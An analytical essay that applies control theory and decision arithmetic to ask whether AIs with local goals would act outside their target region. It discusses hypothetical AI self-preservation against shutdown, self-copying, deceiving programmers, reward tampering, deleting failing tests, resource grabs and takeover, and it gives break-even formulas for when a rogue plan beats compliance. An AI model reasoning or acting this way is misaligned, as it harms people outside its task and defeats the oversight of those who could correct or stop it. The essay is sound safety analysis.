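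Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on defence by counteraction. He presents it as a game in which one player chooses a disturbance, the regulator sees the choice and picks a response, and a fixed table gives the outcome. Suppose there are nine disturbances and three responses, and that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the regulator gives the same response. Any one outcome can then result from at most three disturbances, one for each response. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes, however well the regulator plays.

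Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities, usually as a logarithm. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the responses and V_O that of the outcomes, then V_O is at least V_D − V_R. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction to Ashby's result, subtracts a further term K for passive buffering, which gives

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K

A codebase AI might face 64 kinds of fault, which is 6 bits of variety, and have eight kinds of repair, which is 3 bits. With no buffering, at least 3 bits of variety remain, which means at least eight different outcomes. If the AI isolates the program so that only eight distinguishable kinds of fault can reach it, the buffering K is 3 bits and the minimum remaining variety falls to zero. The AI could also learn more kinds of repair. Neither change requires it to act on the people who cause the faults.

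The AI might also find that the faults have less variety than it thought. Ashby strongly emphasizes this possibility, which he calls finding a constraint in the disturbances. Faults that appear unrelated may always occur together or reach the program by the same route. One response can then deal with several of them.

Meeting the law's condition is necessary for success but may not be enough, because the condition depends on the number of kinds of disturbance and not on their size. A regulator with enough different responses also needs at least one that is strong enough. A heater with a thousand settings has far more variety than one with ten, but if both have a maximum output of 3,000 W, neither can heat the room above 10 °C when it is −10 °C outside. In the game, that weather would be a row of the table with no winning entry.

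### Four responses to a larger threat

When a threat exceeds the AI's control authority, the AI has several options, which we can order by how far from the target it intends to change something.

| Response | Room | Codebase | A threat that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reserves | A charged battery or a tank of hot water | Backups and local copies of libraries | A power cut longer than the battery lasts; a fault already present in every backup |
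| Harden the edge | Insulation and a locked door | Libraries pinned to fixed versions; fewer accounts that can change files | A bulldozer; a newly discovered flaw in a pinned version |
| Watch distant conditions | Weather forecasts and notices of planned power cuts | Security notices and expiry dates | Anything too large to counter even with warning |
| Act at the source | Pay to have trees cut back from the power line | Send a repair to the people who maintain a library | Sources that the AI can't find or influence |

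Reserves can be compact. A cubic metre of water heated from 28 °C to 90 °C stores about 72 kWh, so a tank in the corner of the room could in principle keep the room warm through a day without power. A week would take seven such tanks. In the codebase, local copies of libraries let the AI rebuild the program after somebody deletes the originals from a public server, and backups let it undo a bad edit. But if the AI keeps 14 nightly backups and a fault goes unnoticed for a month, every backup contains the fault. Like the heater, these reserves protect against only some kinds of disturbance.

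Hardening the edge reduces how much of a disturbance gets in. If the AI has insulation fitted that halves the room's heat loss to 75 W per degree, the same heater can keep the room at 20 °C when it is as cold as −20 °C outside. If the power fails when it is 0 °C outside, the room takes about two hours to fall to 18 °C, and the reserve needed for a day shrinks to 36 kWh. Pinning versions similarly limits how much outside changes affect the codebase. Ordering insulation does have effects outside the room, because somebody has to make and deliver it, but the change the AI wants is in its own walls.

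The AI may also need to know about things much further away than anything it changes. Ashby points out that an ordinary thermostat-controlled water bath can't react to a person approaching with a cold flask, because it gets no information about the flask until the water starts to cool. A mouse that sees a cat coming can reach its hole before the cat strikes. A cable message about a ship with a perishable cargo lets the port prepare for its arrival without affecting the ship.

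Control theorists make this distinction according to whether the controller can measure a disturbance before it acts. *Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) gives a definition of a robust controlled invariant set for each case. If the controller can't measure the disturbance first, one action must work for every disturbance it might face. If it can, it may choose a different action for each disturbance, which makes the definition easier to satisfy.

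A forecast can make a large difference. Suppose the room AI must keep the room between 18 and 22 °C but can set the heater only once a day, at midnight, and the outdoor temperature then stays constant until the next midnight. Over a whole day, the room's temperature follows the outdoor temperature almost degree for degree. Without a forecast, if the outdoor temperature is normally 10 °C, the AI can keep the room in range only on days within about 2 degrees of that. With a perfect forecast, it can do so on any day from −2 °C to 22 °C, using the same heater and without affecting the weather.

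More warning doesn't always help. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) gives an artificial example in which the disturbance has no effect on the system, so the controller can hold exactly the same states however much warning it has. The room is a more practical example. If it is 0 °C outside and the AI learns that the power will fail in six hours, it can't preheat the room, because the heater is already at full power. The warning is useful only if the AI has somewhere to store energy. Similarly, Trodden and colleagues note that beyond the critical size, detecting an attack on a control system doesn't enable the operator to keep the system safe.

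An AI may have good reason to monitor the weather, the grid and the people who write the software libraries it uses, without having any reason to influence them. But monitoring can be hard to separate from acting. Reading a public security notice changes almost nothing outside the target region. If the AI logs in to a maintainer's computer to see what the next release contains, or puts its own sensors on the power company's equipment, it is acting outside the region to get information.

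Of the four responses, only acting at the source is always an outside action. It can be benign, since software maintainers generally welcome a good repair. Sending a one-line correction to a library's maintainers may also take less work than keeping a private copy of the library for years, so an AI that cared only about minimizing effort would sometimes act at the source first, even if it could protect its target locally.

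### Robustness and the search for more of it

If the AI can't counter a threat, the target may be lost. Ashby notes that organisms in this position very often perish. He also mentions lowering the standard, which he considers somewhat trivial. For the room, letting the temperature fall to 18 °C during the day without power would reduce the energy needed from 72 kWh to about 62 kWh. He says another option, increasing the scope and power of the regulator until it is adequate, must never be forgotten, but he doesn't discuss it in detail.

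Ashby doesn't claim that a regulator will try to increase its own power, though that last option sounds much like instrumental convergence. He assumes that outside considerations have already settled which states are acceptable, and he distinguishes the regulator from whoever has a stake in the outcome, who can either do the regulating or build a machine to do it. If a room is too cold, its owner might buy a larger heater, and the thermostat need play no part in the decision.

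Control theory leaves the same gap. Suppose a policy keeps the room at 20 °C for every outdoor temperature from 0 °C to 20 °C while the mains is on. The policy is robust to that class of disturbances, and would still be robust if the weather became less variable. This doesn't imply that it would work at −10 °C or during a power cut, or that it includes any attempt to prepare for them. A simple thermostat with this heater is robust in this sense without ever ordering insulation, and a far more capable AI could be robust in the same way.

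Regulators can become more robust without seeking to. Ashby explains shells and brains by natural selection, which favours organisms whose defences work better. Over many generations this can produce tortoises with thicker shells, without any tortoise trying to grow one. A company that kept replacing its heating controllers with whichever model failed least often could produce a similar trend. Depending on what the company allowed and what worked, the trend might favour better insulation, larger batteries, or controllers that interfere with the grid. We would have to look at how the company chose the controllers to know which, because we couldn't infer it from each one's robustness to some disturbances.

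We can conclude that the room AI itself has reason to withstand a wider class of disturbances only if we add a premise about what it maximizes, such as the probability that the room stays warm. If its goal is just to be able to hold the room against every disturbance in a stated class, it can't do any better once it has that ability. But an AI that maximizes the probability of warmth could still do better by withstanding disturbances outside the class that might still occur.

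## Why might an agent with a local goal still act far away?

A maximizer is an agent that takes whichever action makes success most likely, however small the gain. If the AI in charge of the room is a maximizer, there is a short argument that its local goal leads to outside action, meaning action intended to change something beyond the target region and its edge. The argument has five premises.

1. The agent is a maximizer, so it takes whichever available action makes its target most likely to hold.
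2. The probability that the target holds never reaches 1.
3. Some of the remaining threats to the target begin outside the target region.
4. Some outside action would reduce those threats, and would leave the total chance of failure lower than before.
5. The agent gives no weight to what happens outside the target region.

Therefore the agent acts outside whenever this raises the probability of success at all.

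Strictly speaking, the premise about maximizing includes the one about indifference, because an agent that maximizes only the probability of a warm room has no other concerns. Separating them is still useful because a designer could change either one alone. An agent could maximize a score that also counts damage outside the room, or it could ignore the outside completely but stop trying once it was 99.9% sure of success. The fourth premise is about the total chance of failure because acting outside the room can create new dangers, for example by provoking people to intervene.

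### Nine chances in a million

Suppose the AI has to protect a vaccine storage room for one year. At first the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The AI installs insulation, a second heater and a larger battery, which cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. Most of the remaining danger is a power failure that outlasts the battery. The AI could cut the chance of failure again, to 1 in 1,000,000, by having 10,000 trees felled along the power line.

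The felling raises the probability of success from 0.99999 to 0.999999, a gain of 9 in a million. If the vaccine is worth £1 million to its owner, the local measures were worth £990 on average, and the felling is worth £9. No sensible owner would clear a forest for £9, but a maximizer would, because it compares only the two probabilities and 0.999999 is larger.

To see how much depends on indifference, let Δp be the gain in the probability of success, D the amount of damage done outside, and w the weight the agent gives to each unit of damage, on a scale where losing the vaccine counts as 1. The agent acts if

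Δp > w × D

If w is zero, any gain is enough reason for the agent to act, however much damage that does. But if the agent counted losing a tree as just one billionth as bad as losing the vaccine, losing 10,000 trees would be 10 millionths as bad. That is slightly more than the gain, so the agent would leave the trees standing.

For a one-year goal, the argument works only if the agent is almost completely indifferent to what happens outside its target region. After the local measures, the remaining chance of failure is 10 in a million, so even perfect outside actions couldn't reduce it by more than that. A very small concern for the outside would rule out most of these actions, but the designer has to make that concern cover the right things. A penalty for felling trees would not stop the AI from taking a hospital's backup generator.

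### What the goal leaves out

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully, mainly because it would be indifferent to anything its goal leaves out. He expected such a robot to resist being turned off, to break into other machines and copy itself, and to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that nothing in the robot's goal gives murder a negative weight. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug the robot, it would have a reason to kill him, because it can't win games while unplugged.

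Omohundro's chess robot aims to win as many games as possible against good players, so it always has more to gain, even if it is certain of every win so far. Extra money would buy it chess books and tutors, and extra computers would improve its play. The room AI doesn't have this reason to acquire resources, because the room can't get any better than 20 °C.

Omohundro's point about self-protection applies to local goals. Damage usually happens in one place, so he expects systems to spread their data and copies of themselves over many places. An AI that heats a room doesn't have to run near it. If its software runs in a single data centre, a fire there could leave the room cold, and a copy in another city would reduce that danger. An agent with a target region of a few dozen cubic metres could therefore have reason to occupy machines on several continents. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*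 (2016), Omohundro applies this reasoning to almost any simple goal, except for a few "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has stated the indifference premise more generally. He warns that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the rest to extreme values, which is bad if we care about any of those other variables. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, quotes him in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017).

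The room AI's objective depends on the temperature of the room and leaves out the number of trees beside the power line. The AI fells all of those trees because each one it removes makes a power failure slightly less likely, and the objective includes no penalty for removing them. It has no such reason to touch a forest on an island with no connection to the grid. An agent that is indifferent to distant things has no objection to changing them, but it has a reason to do so only if the change would help it achieve its goal.

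Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate indifference with chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, though few people want to harm them and many try to protect them. People destroy their habitat for land and wood. People do give chimpanzees some weight, but not enough to outweigh the large gains from using the land. In the calculation about trees, a tiny weight was enough to save them because felling them gained the AI only 9 in a million.

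Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments of Omohundro and others intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalize them. A formal model can show that the conclusion follows from the premises, but whether a particular AI is a maximizer, or gives no weight to anything outside its target region, depends on how people built it.

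### The broom and the last tenth of a percent

In the same talk, Soares considers a goal that seems to have a clear end, filling a cauldron with water. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do this, and it floods the place. Soares imagines that Mickey wrote a program for the broom. The program scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full. It searches through the broom's possible actions, predicts the average score of each, and chooses one with a relatively high predicted score.

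The broom gains nothing from extra buckets once the cauldron is full, but it still has a reason to continue if it has spare resources and is only 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Another pail would make success slightly more likely in either case, so the broom's remaining doubt leads it to keep fetching water until it causes a flood. Soares also blames Mickey for leaving everything else Mickey cares about out of the broom's score, but Soares's argument depends most on the premise that the probability of success never reaches 1.

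Soares assumes only that the broom takes the best action it can find, since it may not have time to consider every option. A room AI with a limited search could also choose to fell the trees, provided it thought of doing so and preferred a higher probability of success to a lower one.

A person who can turn the system off is also a threat to the target. For the room AI, an owner walking over to switch off the heating is an outside threat, just as a storm is. In the film, Mickey tries to stop the broom and fails. Soares considers this realistic for a system that models its surroundings well enough to predict that a shutdown would lower its score. Such a system might copy itself to the internet or trick the programmers into thinking it was safer than it was. Soares concludes that designers have to do extra work to make such systems accept shutdown, not that shutting them down is impossible.

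He adds that a system may act outside its region even if the system as a whole isn't a maximizer. A system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that maximize something else, such as memory efficiency. A room AI might accept 99.9% while a planning program inside it kept searching for more computing power. Checking only the system's overall goal would miss this.

### Doubt about one's own success

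The broom worries partly about leaks, which are events in the world. An agent can also doubt whether it has succeeded even if nothing more will happen to the target. In an example from a 2012 paper by Nick Bostrom, quoted in Jason Crawford's (2023) essay on power-seeking AI, an AI has the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it tests repeatedly whether they meet the specification and keeps acquiring resources for more tests. Each test brings a smaller benefit than the last, but the AI continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

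Suppose the AI starts with a 1 in 100 chance that the batch is faulty, and each test catches nine faulty batches out of ten. If the tests are independent, one pass reduces the doubt to about 1 in 1,000 and five passes reduce it to about 1 in 10 million, but it never reaches zero. Now suppose every test uses the same gauge, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the gauge passes everything. Repeating the test cannot reduce the doubt below about 1 in a million, which is the chance that the batch is faulty and the gauge is useless. To reduce it further, the AI needs to use a second gauge or investigate the company that made the first.

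Uncertainty about a small object can cause an agent to act far away from it, as in the example of the room's thermometer in the comments on *Locality of goals*.

But testing doesn't improve the paperclips. If the AI's goal is that the 32 paperclips exist, a test is useful only because the AI can repair any fault it finds, as Bostrom's example allows. Once the AI can't make repairs, perhaps because it has run out of wire and can't get more, further testing gains nothing. An AI whose goal is to be certain would still have reason to continue. Bostrom's example therefore relies most on the premise that the probability never reaches 1, and also on the AI having nothing else worth doing with its resources.

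### Reaching, being certain and keeping

People tend to confuse three kinds of goal in these examples, but each kind leaves an agent with different work to do once the target condition is first met.

| Goal | The room | The codebase | What can still go wrong after the target first holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a state once | Get the room to 20 °C at some moment before noon | Produce one version that works | Nothing |
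| Be certain that it happened | Establish that the room did reach 20 °C | Establish that the version really worked | A faulty instrument, a forged record, an error in the agent's reasoning |
| Keep the state for ever | Never let the room fall below 19 °C | Keep the program working for all time | Any later event that can reach the target |

Yudkowsky's example of a strawberry on a plate belongs in the first row. Soares describes the task as putting a strawberry on a plate without causing any catastrophic side effects. He said in 2017 that he couldn't write a program for a smarter-than-human AI to do even this, however large a computer he had. The strawberry needs little protection, because the AI has succeeded once it is on the plate and nothing that happens afterwards can change this. The hard part is the condition about side effects, which someone has to add because the goal of putting a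 strawberry on a plate doesn't include it. Of the five premises, indifference to the outside therefore matters most in this example.

An agent that only needs to reach a state once can still have reason to act outside its target region beforehand. Soares repeats Russell's example of a robot that, on its way to fetch milk, takes the safer of two routes because it can't return with the milk if something destroys it. Similarly, an AI with a strawberry to place might guard against anyone who could stop it in the next ten seconds, but such threats are few and mostly nearby.

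People put strawberries on plates every day without securing the kitchen first, but this is weak evidence that a maximizer with a modest goal would show the same restraint, because people have other things to do and care about their neighbours. We can't tell from their behaviour whether they stop because they aren't maximizing anything or because they give weight to other things, and an AI might lack either kind of restraint.

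Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a similar example, an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It predicts that the AI could probably still find ways to spend energy on making extra sure that the car was red, and on defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. Making extra sure makes sense if the goal is to be certain that the car is red, or if the goal is to paint the car and the AI might have missed a patch. The defences only make sense if the car has to stay red. If the goal is to have painted the car red once, someone painting it blue the next year doesn't threaten that goal.

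The supplement lists three ways an AI might never be satisfied. It might have one preference among many that no amount of resources can fully satisfy, one goal it is never certain it has achieved, or one thing it wants to defend until the end of time. It compares the first case to a person who needs only so much oxygen but always wants to make the world better, and so is never satisfied overall. This may be a good reason to expect trouble from AIs with many complicated goals, but the trouble would come from a goal other than the local one. The cases that matter for the room and the codebase are the other two, uncertainty and permanent defence.

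### What a longer horizon does to small gains

Permanent defence changes the arithmetic. Suppose the chance of losing the vaccine is h in each year, and the AI has to protect it for T years. The probability of success is then

(1 − h)ᵀ

which is close to e^(−hT) when h is small. With local measures only, h is 1 in 100,000. If the AI also keeps the power line clear of trees every year, h is 1 in 1,000,000.

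| Horizon | Success with local measures only | Success with outside action too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.999% | 99.9999% | 9 in a million |
| 1,000 years | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.005% | 37% | 37 percentage points |

Over one year, a very small concern for the trees was enough to save them. Over a million years, the same yearly reduction in risk raises the AI's chance of success from almost none to a reasonable one. An agent would have to give substantial weight to the world outside its target region to refuse a gain that large, and it wouldn't need to be an obsessive maximizer to find the gain attractive.

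If the target has to hold for ever, any constant yearly risk h, however small, drives the probability of success towards zero, so the AI has to keep lowering the risk. If h started at 1 in 100,000 and halved every century, the total chance of failure over all time would be only about 0.2%. But this would require defences that keep improving without end, and a room has limited space for batteries. The AI would also have to consider threats that nobody plans for in a normal building. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions aliens who might arrive millions of years from now, and predicts that an AI with something to defend for ever would gather matter and build defences against them.

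The argument therefore depends largely on how long the AI's goal lasts. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in the magazine *The Argument*, identifies an unstated premise that anyone building a superintelligent AI in the near term must also give it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. The reviewer finds that the book barely argues for this. The criticism is especially strong for local goals, because protecting the vaccine for ever would call for a programme to fortify the solar system, while protecting it until Friday would take only a battery.

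### A camera that must always see a 1

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Its target region is even smaller than the room. In an article for The Conversation, they illustrate the problem with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to indicate how good the world is. The agent sees this number through a camera, receives it as a reward, and chooses its actions to make future rewards as high as possible. Training an AI this way is called reinforcement learning.

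All of the agent's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. The reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. A sufficiently advanced agent would notice both possibilities and test them if it could do so with little effort, for instance by putting paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent starts trying to maximize the number the camera records and no longer has any reason to improve the world.

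Omohundro considered a similar failure in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If a chess robot's goal is to make the number in its register of wins as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. This doesn't help with the agent that Cohen and colleagues describe, because that agent isn't told its goal directly. It has to infer the goal from its rewards, and no observation can rule out that the goal is the reward itself.

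The agent could get the highest possible reward by putting a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of its camera. By the measure in *Locality of goals*, this goal is nearly as local as a goal can be, since it concerns only the agent's own camera. But the agent also has to make sure that the camera keeps seeing a 1. In their article for The Conversation, the researchers say that asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and argue that more energy can always reduce the risk. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and use it to build a fortress around the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that the agent would use an extraordinary amount of energy just to guard against the remote possibility of a comet.

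The *Alignment Newsletter* predicted tampering for extremely local goals and resource acquisition for extremely nonlocal ones, but the camera agent would do both. It would tamper because its goal is so local, then acquire resources to protect the result. If Cohen and colleagues are right, shrinking a target region won't reliably make an agent less ambitious. A coding AI that deleted its failing tests might likewise try to stop anyone from restoring them.

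The argument relies most on the premises that the probability of success never reaches 1 and that the agent's horizon never ends. An agent whose reward stopped at the end of a short episode would have much less future reward to protect. The conclusion about energy also needs two strong assumptions about the agent's abilities, which the article states explicitly. It must be possible for an agent to gain that much power, and sufficiently advanced agents must beat humans in direct competition. If either assumption fails, the agent might still want such defences but be unable to build them.

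### How hard would the agent have to try?

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* grants that, for many utility functions, a maximizing agent has an interest in controlling anything that affects the outcome. It makes exceptions for utility functions that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future. The room AI falls under the second exception if it has to keep the room warm only until tonight. It falls under the first if it just has to provide a warm room, which is easy, but not if it has to guarantee one, which is impossible.

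Crawford objects to the premise that the agent is a maximizer. He discusses an example from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, in which an AI has to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. For every plan that succeeds with a probability of 0.999…, there is a slightly better plan that uses up one more star. Crawford sees no reason why anyone would build such a system. He argues that building fortresses and using up stars is a terrible return on investment, and that people have an economic incentive to build AIs that understand what a good return is.

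The £9 calculation supports Crawford in the one-year case. An AI that weighed costs as the vaccine's owner does would stop at insulation and a battery. But a maximizer could calculate that the felling was worth only £9 to the owner, not care, and carry it out anyway. Crawford's point therefore depends on whether developers can build the owner's sense of proportion into the AI's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would manage to make an AI that reliably limits its effort. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they argue that even a lazy AI might create a harder-working one to do its task, if it could do so easily, and wouldn't object to the new AI's methods. They add that companies have little commercial reason to make lazy AIs. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that training an AI to hold back would change it only superficially, and that the change wouldn't last as the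 AI became superintelligent. This is because they think pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing it a little and then stopping.

Crawford had already come across the worry on Arbital that a lazy AI might build a harder-working one, and called it piling speculation on top of speculation. That seems too dismissive, since people often delegate work to more energetic helpers. But the argument shows only that a lazy AI might accept such a plan. If turning up the heater gives the room AI the 99.9% it needs, building a second AI is extra work for no benefit. The danger is greater for a difficult task, where building a harder-working AI could be the easiest way to succeed. The prediction about training is a claim about how minds develop, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say their analogies simplify a reason that is harder to convey.

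AIs may come to want things that no one intended them to want, such as a high score from a grader. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, recommends that developers consider giving AIs some of these things when they are easy to provide, as long as the AIs aren't caught behaving dangerously. An AI that already gets its high score has less to gain from fighting its developers. But the post also warns that AIs with easily satisfied preferences would still be at high risk of taking control once they were vastly more powerful than humanity. An AI that powerful might risk little by securing its score by force, whereas a weaker one that tried could easily lose the score it already had.

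## When would acting far away defeat a local goal?

An AI that uses force to protect its target can lose it, even if the target was in little danger before. Milder outside actions carry the same risk. If the room AI has 10,000 trees cut down along the power line, the landowner may find out who ordered the work, and the AI's owner may switch the AI off. This is an induced threat, a danger to the target that the agent's own outside action creates. A maximizer has reason to act outside only if the threat it removes is larger than the one it creates.

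### The break-even condition

Let q be the chance that an outside threat spoils the target if the agent leaves the threat alone, and r the share of that threat that an outside action would remove. Let s be the chance that the action provokes people into stopping the agent and the target fails as a result. As long as these chances are small, the action makes success more likely if

r × q > s

Suppose q is 1 in 10,000, the action would remove nine tenths of it, and s is 1%. The action would lower the chance of failure by 0.009 percentage points but add about one percentage point, raising the total from 0.01% to about 1%. A maximizer would therefore leave the trees standing, even though it gives them no weight.

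Now suppose q is 30%, because a storm brings down the line about every third winter. If the AI does nothing, it has a 70% chance of keeping the room warm for the year. If it has the trees felled, the storm risk drops to 3%, and with the 1% induced threat included, its chance of success is about 96%. With these values of r and s, felling the trees helps only if q is above about 1.1%.

Money and computing time that the AI spends far away are no longer available at home. If this adds c to the chance of failure, the condition becomes

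r × q > s + c

For example, the AI might pay for the felling with money it had set aside to service its second heater. If that raises the chance of a heating failure by half a percentage point, the felling is worthwhile only if the outside threat poses a risk of more than about 1.7%. Similarly, a coding AI that spends time examining other people's libraries has less time to test its own program.

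A longer horizon favours outside action only if the agent runs the risk of provoking a response just once. Suppose the threat is 1 in 10,000 every year, and burying the power line would permanently remove nine tenths of it, at a single 1% risk of provoking a fatal response. Burying the line then makes success more likely if the goal lasts at least about 112 years. Felling trees has to be repeated because they grow back, and if the AI runs the 1% risk every year, felling makes success less likely over any horizon. Felling looked better over longer horizons in the earlier comparison only because nobody in that example objected to it.

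### What happens to the target when people step in?

The induced threat, s, depends on how likely people are to stop the AI and on how likely the target is to fail if they do. With many local goals, the people who would stop the AI also want the goal to be met. The owner of the vaccine, for example, wants the room to stay warm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner finds out about the trees and switches off the AI, and if that happens, a 1% chance that the vaccine spoils while the owner connects an ordinary thermostat. Then s is 10% × 1%, or 0.1%.

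A shared goal therefore makes punishment a weaker deterrent and gives the AI less to gain by resisting people, since it loses little if they stop it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as bad for an AI whatever its goal, so an AI could want to avoid it without disliking people. That seems too general for the room AI. An owner who is about to sell the building endangers the target, but a maximizer that cared only about the room would welcome an owner's plan to replace it with a better controller, since that would make a warm room more likely.

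By contrast, if someone stopped the agent that holds a sheet of paper in front of its own camera, they would almost certainly take the paper away, because nobody else wants the camera to keep seeing a 1.

### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller account of these incentives in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He asks when an AI would go rogue, that is, seek or keep power in problematic ways that nobody intended. His conditions concern the AI's agency, motivation and incentives. The last column of the table applies them to the codebase, which he doesn't discuss.

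| Condition | What Carlsmith requires | Application to the codebase AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The AI makes plans, compares them and carries out the one it chooses; the plans it considers include rogue ones | An AI that makes one edit at a time may never think of taking over a library maintainer's account |
| Motivation | The AI cares about some consequences of its actions, over a period long enough to gain power and use it | An AI with a bug to fix by this afternoon has little time for either; one that must keep the program working for ten years has plenty |
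| Incentives | The AI's best rogue plan beats its best alternative overall | Stealing the account has to beat sending the maintainer a repair |

Carlsmith expects AIs to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AIs that can complete long and complicated tasks. He is less sure that AIs will meet the incentives condition, even if they are superintelligent. He sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unlimited horizons, and thinks many useful tasks are too short for taking large amounts of power to be worthwhile.

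To explain the incentives, he describes an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. The money would be useful to her, but her decision also depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

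The agent in the argument from residual risk has no scruples, so for that agent the calculation needs only probabilities. Let S be the chance that the target holds if the agent behaves, A the chance if it goes rogue successfully, and F the chance if it tries and fails. If p is its chance of getting away with it, going rogue is better when

p × A + (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose the coding AI has a 95% chance of keeping the program working if it behaves, and 99% if it gains control of the maintainer's account. If a failed attempt to gain control would certainly ruin the program, trying improves the program's chances only if the attempt is at least 96% likely to succeed. If human programmers would take over after a failed attempt and the program would still have an 80% chance, the attempt needs only a 79% chance of success.

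The vaccine room has a 99.999% chance of staying warm with local measures alone, and 99.9999% with the felling. If getting caught meant certain failure, the AI would have to be about 99.9991% sure of getting away with the felling for it to be worth the risk. An AI whose local target is already secure therefore has little reason to take such risks. But if the chance of success were only 70% without outside action and 97% with it, the AI would act outside whenever its chance of getting away with it was above about 72%.

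### Why greater capability can reverse the answer

According to Carlsmith, much of the classic literature on AI takeover can skip most of this calculation because it assumes that takeover is easy. It describes a superintelligent AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to make complete world domination possible. An AI that is almost sure to succeed needn't worry about failing, and if it also has many different ways to take over, it can probably find one that doesn't violate any scruples it has. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be reason enough to do it. Without the assumption that takeover is easy, someone arguing that an AI would attempt it has to show much more about what the AI wants and what it risks.

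Defenders of the argument can accept this and reply that the assumption will become true. Consider again an outside threat of 1 in 10,000, nine tenths of which the AI could remove by acting far away. If acting has a 1% chance of provoking a fatal response, the AI doesn't act beyond its target region. A later version with the same goal, facing the same threat, is a thousand times better at avoiding such a response. Its chance of provoking one is 1 in 100,000, which is below the break-even value of 9 in 100,000, so it acts.

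The later version would probably also be better at protecting the room locally. If it could cut the outside threat to 1 in 100 million without leaving the building, it would have too little to gain from acting outside. But greater intelligence wouldn't improve the heater, and it may well make the AI much better at concealing what it does or persuading people not to interfere. It could therefore reduce the induced threat faster than the outside threat.

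The agent also has to rely on its own estimate of s, so induced threats restrain it only if it recognizes them. An AI that wrongly believes nobody will notice may cut down the trees and lose the room.

Even when the risk of provoking a response restrains the AI, it rules out the actions most likely to provoke one, which may not be the most harmful. Sending a fix to a software library's maintainers is safe for the AI because they will probably be grateful. Secretly changing the order in which a grid operator cuts off districts during a shortage may also be safe for the AI, even though it could leave a hospital elsewhere without power.

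Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid giving a single AI a decisive advantage, partly because other powerful AIs will exist. But he thinks it will be much harder to avoid what he calls global vulnerability, in which people keep control only because AIs choose not to take it or because efforts to restrict them succeed. He includes cases where many AIs go rogue separately. For example, ten thousand room AIs might each see almost no risk in interfering with the grid operator's list to protect their building from power cuts. None of them would want to control the grid, but together they could take control of the list away from the operator.

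### Useful, pursued, or pursued to a catastrophic degree

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

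Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization. People who pursue money mostly do so by working, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Pursuit either. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the argument for existential risk needs.

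His paper doesn't discuss goals about small places, but the distinction is useful for them. A reliable electricity supply makes a warm room more likely, which is an instance of Goal Realization. If the AI buys a generator, it pursues that supply. Pursuing it to a catastrophic degree would mean something like seizing the power stations from the people who run them. On a freezing day the room needs only 3 kW, and a large power station can produce several hundred thousand times as much. An AI that needed only heat would have no reason to want anything like that amount, so a catastrophic version of the argument has to rely on the energy the AI would spend on defence.

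Seizing the power stations could also backfire. Thorstad reports an argument by J. Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people may reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. In the room example, those agents include the engineers who run the power stations and the crews who repair the lines. Until the AI could do all their work itself, disempowering them would be an induced threat to its own heating.

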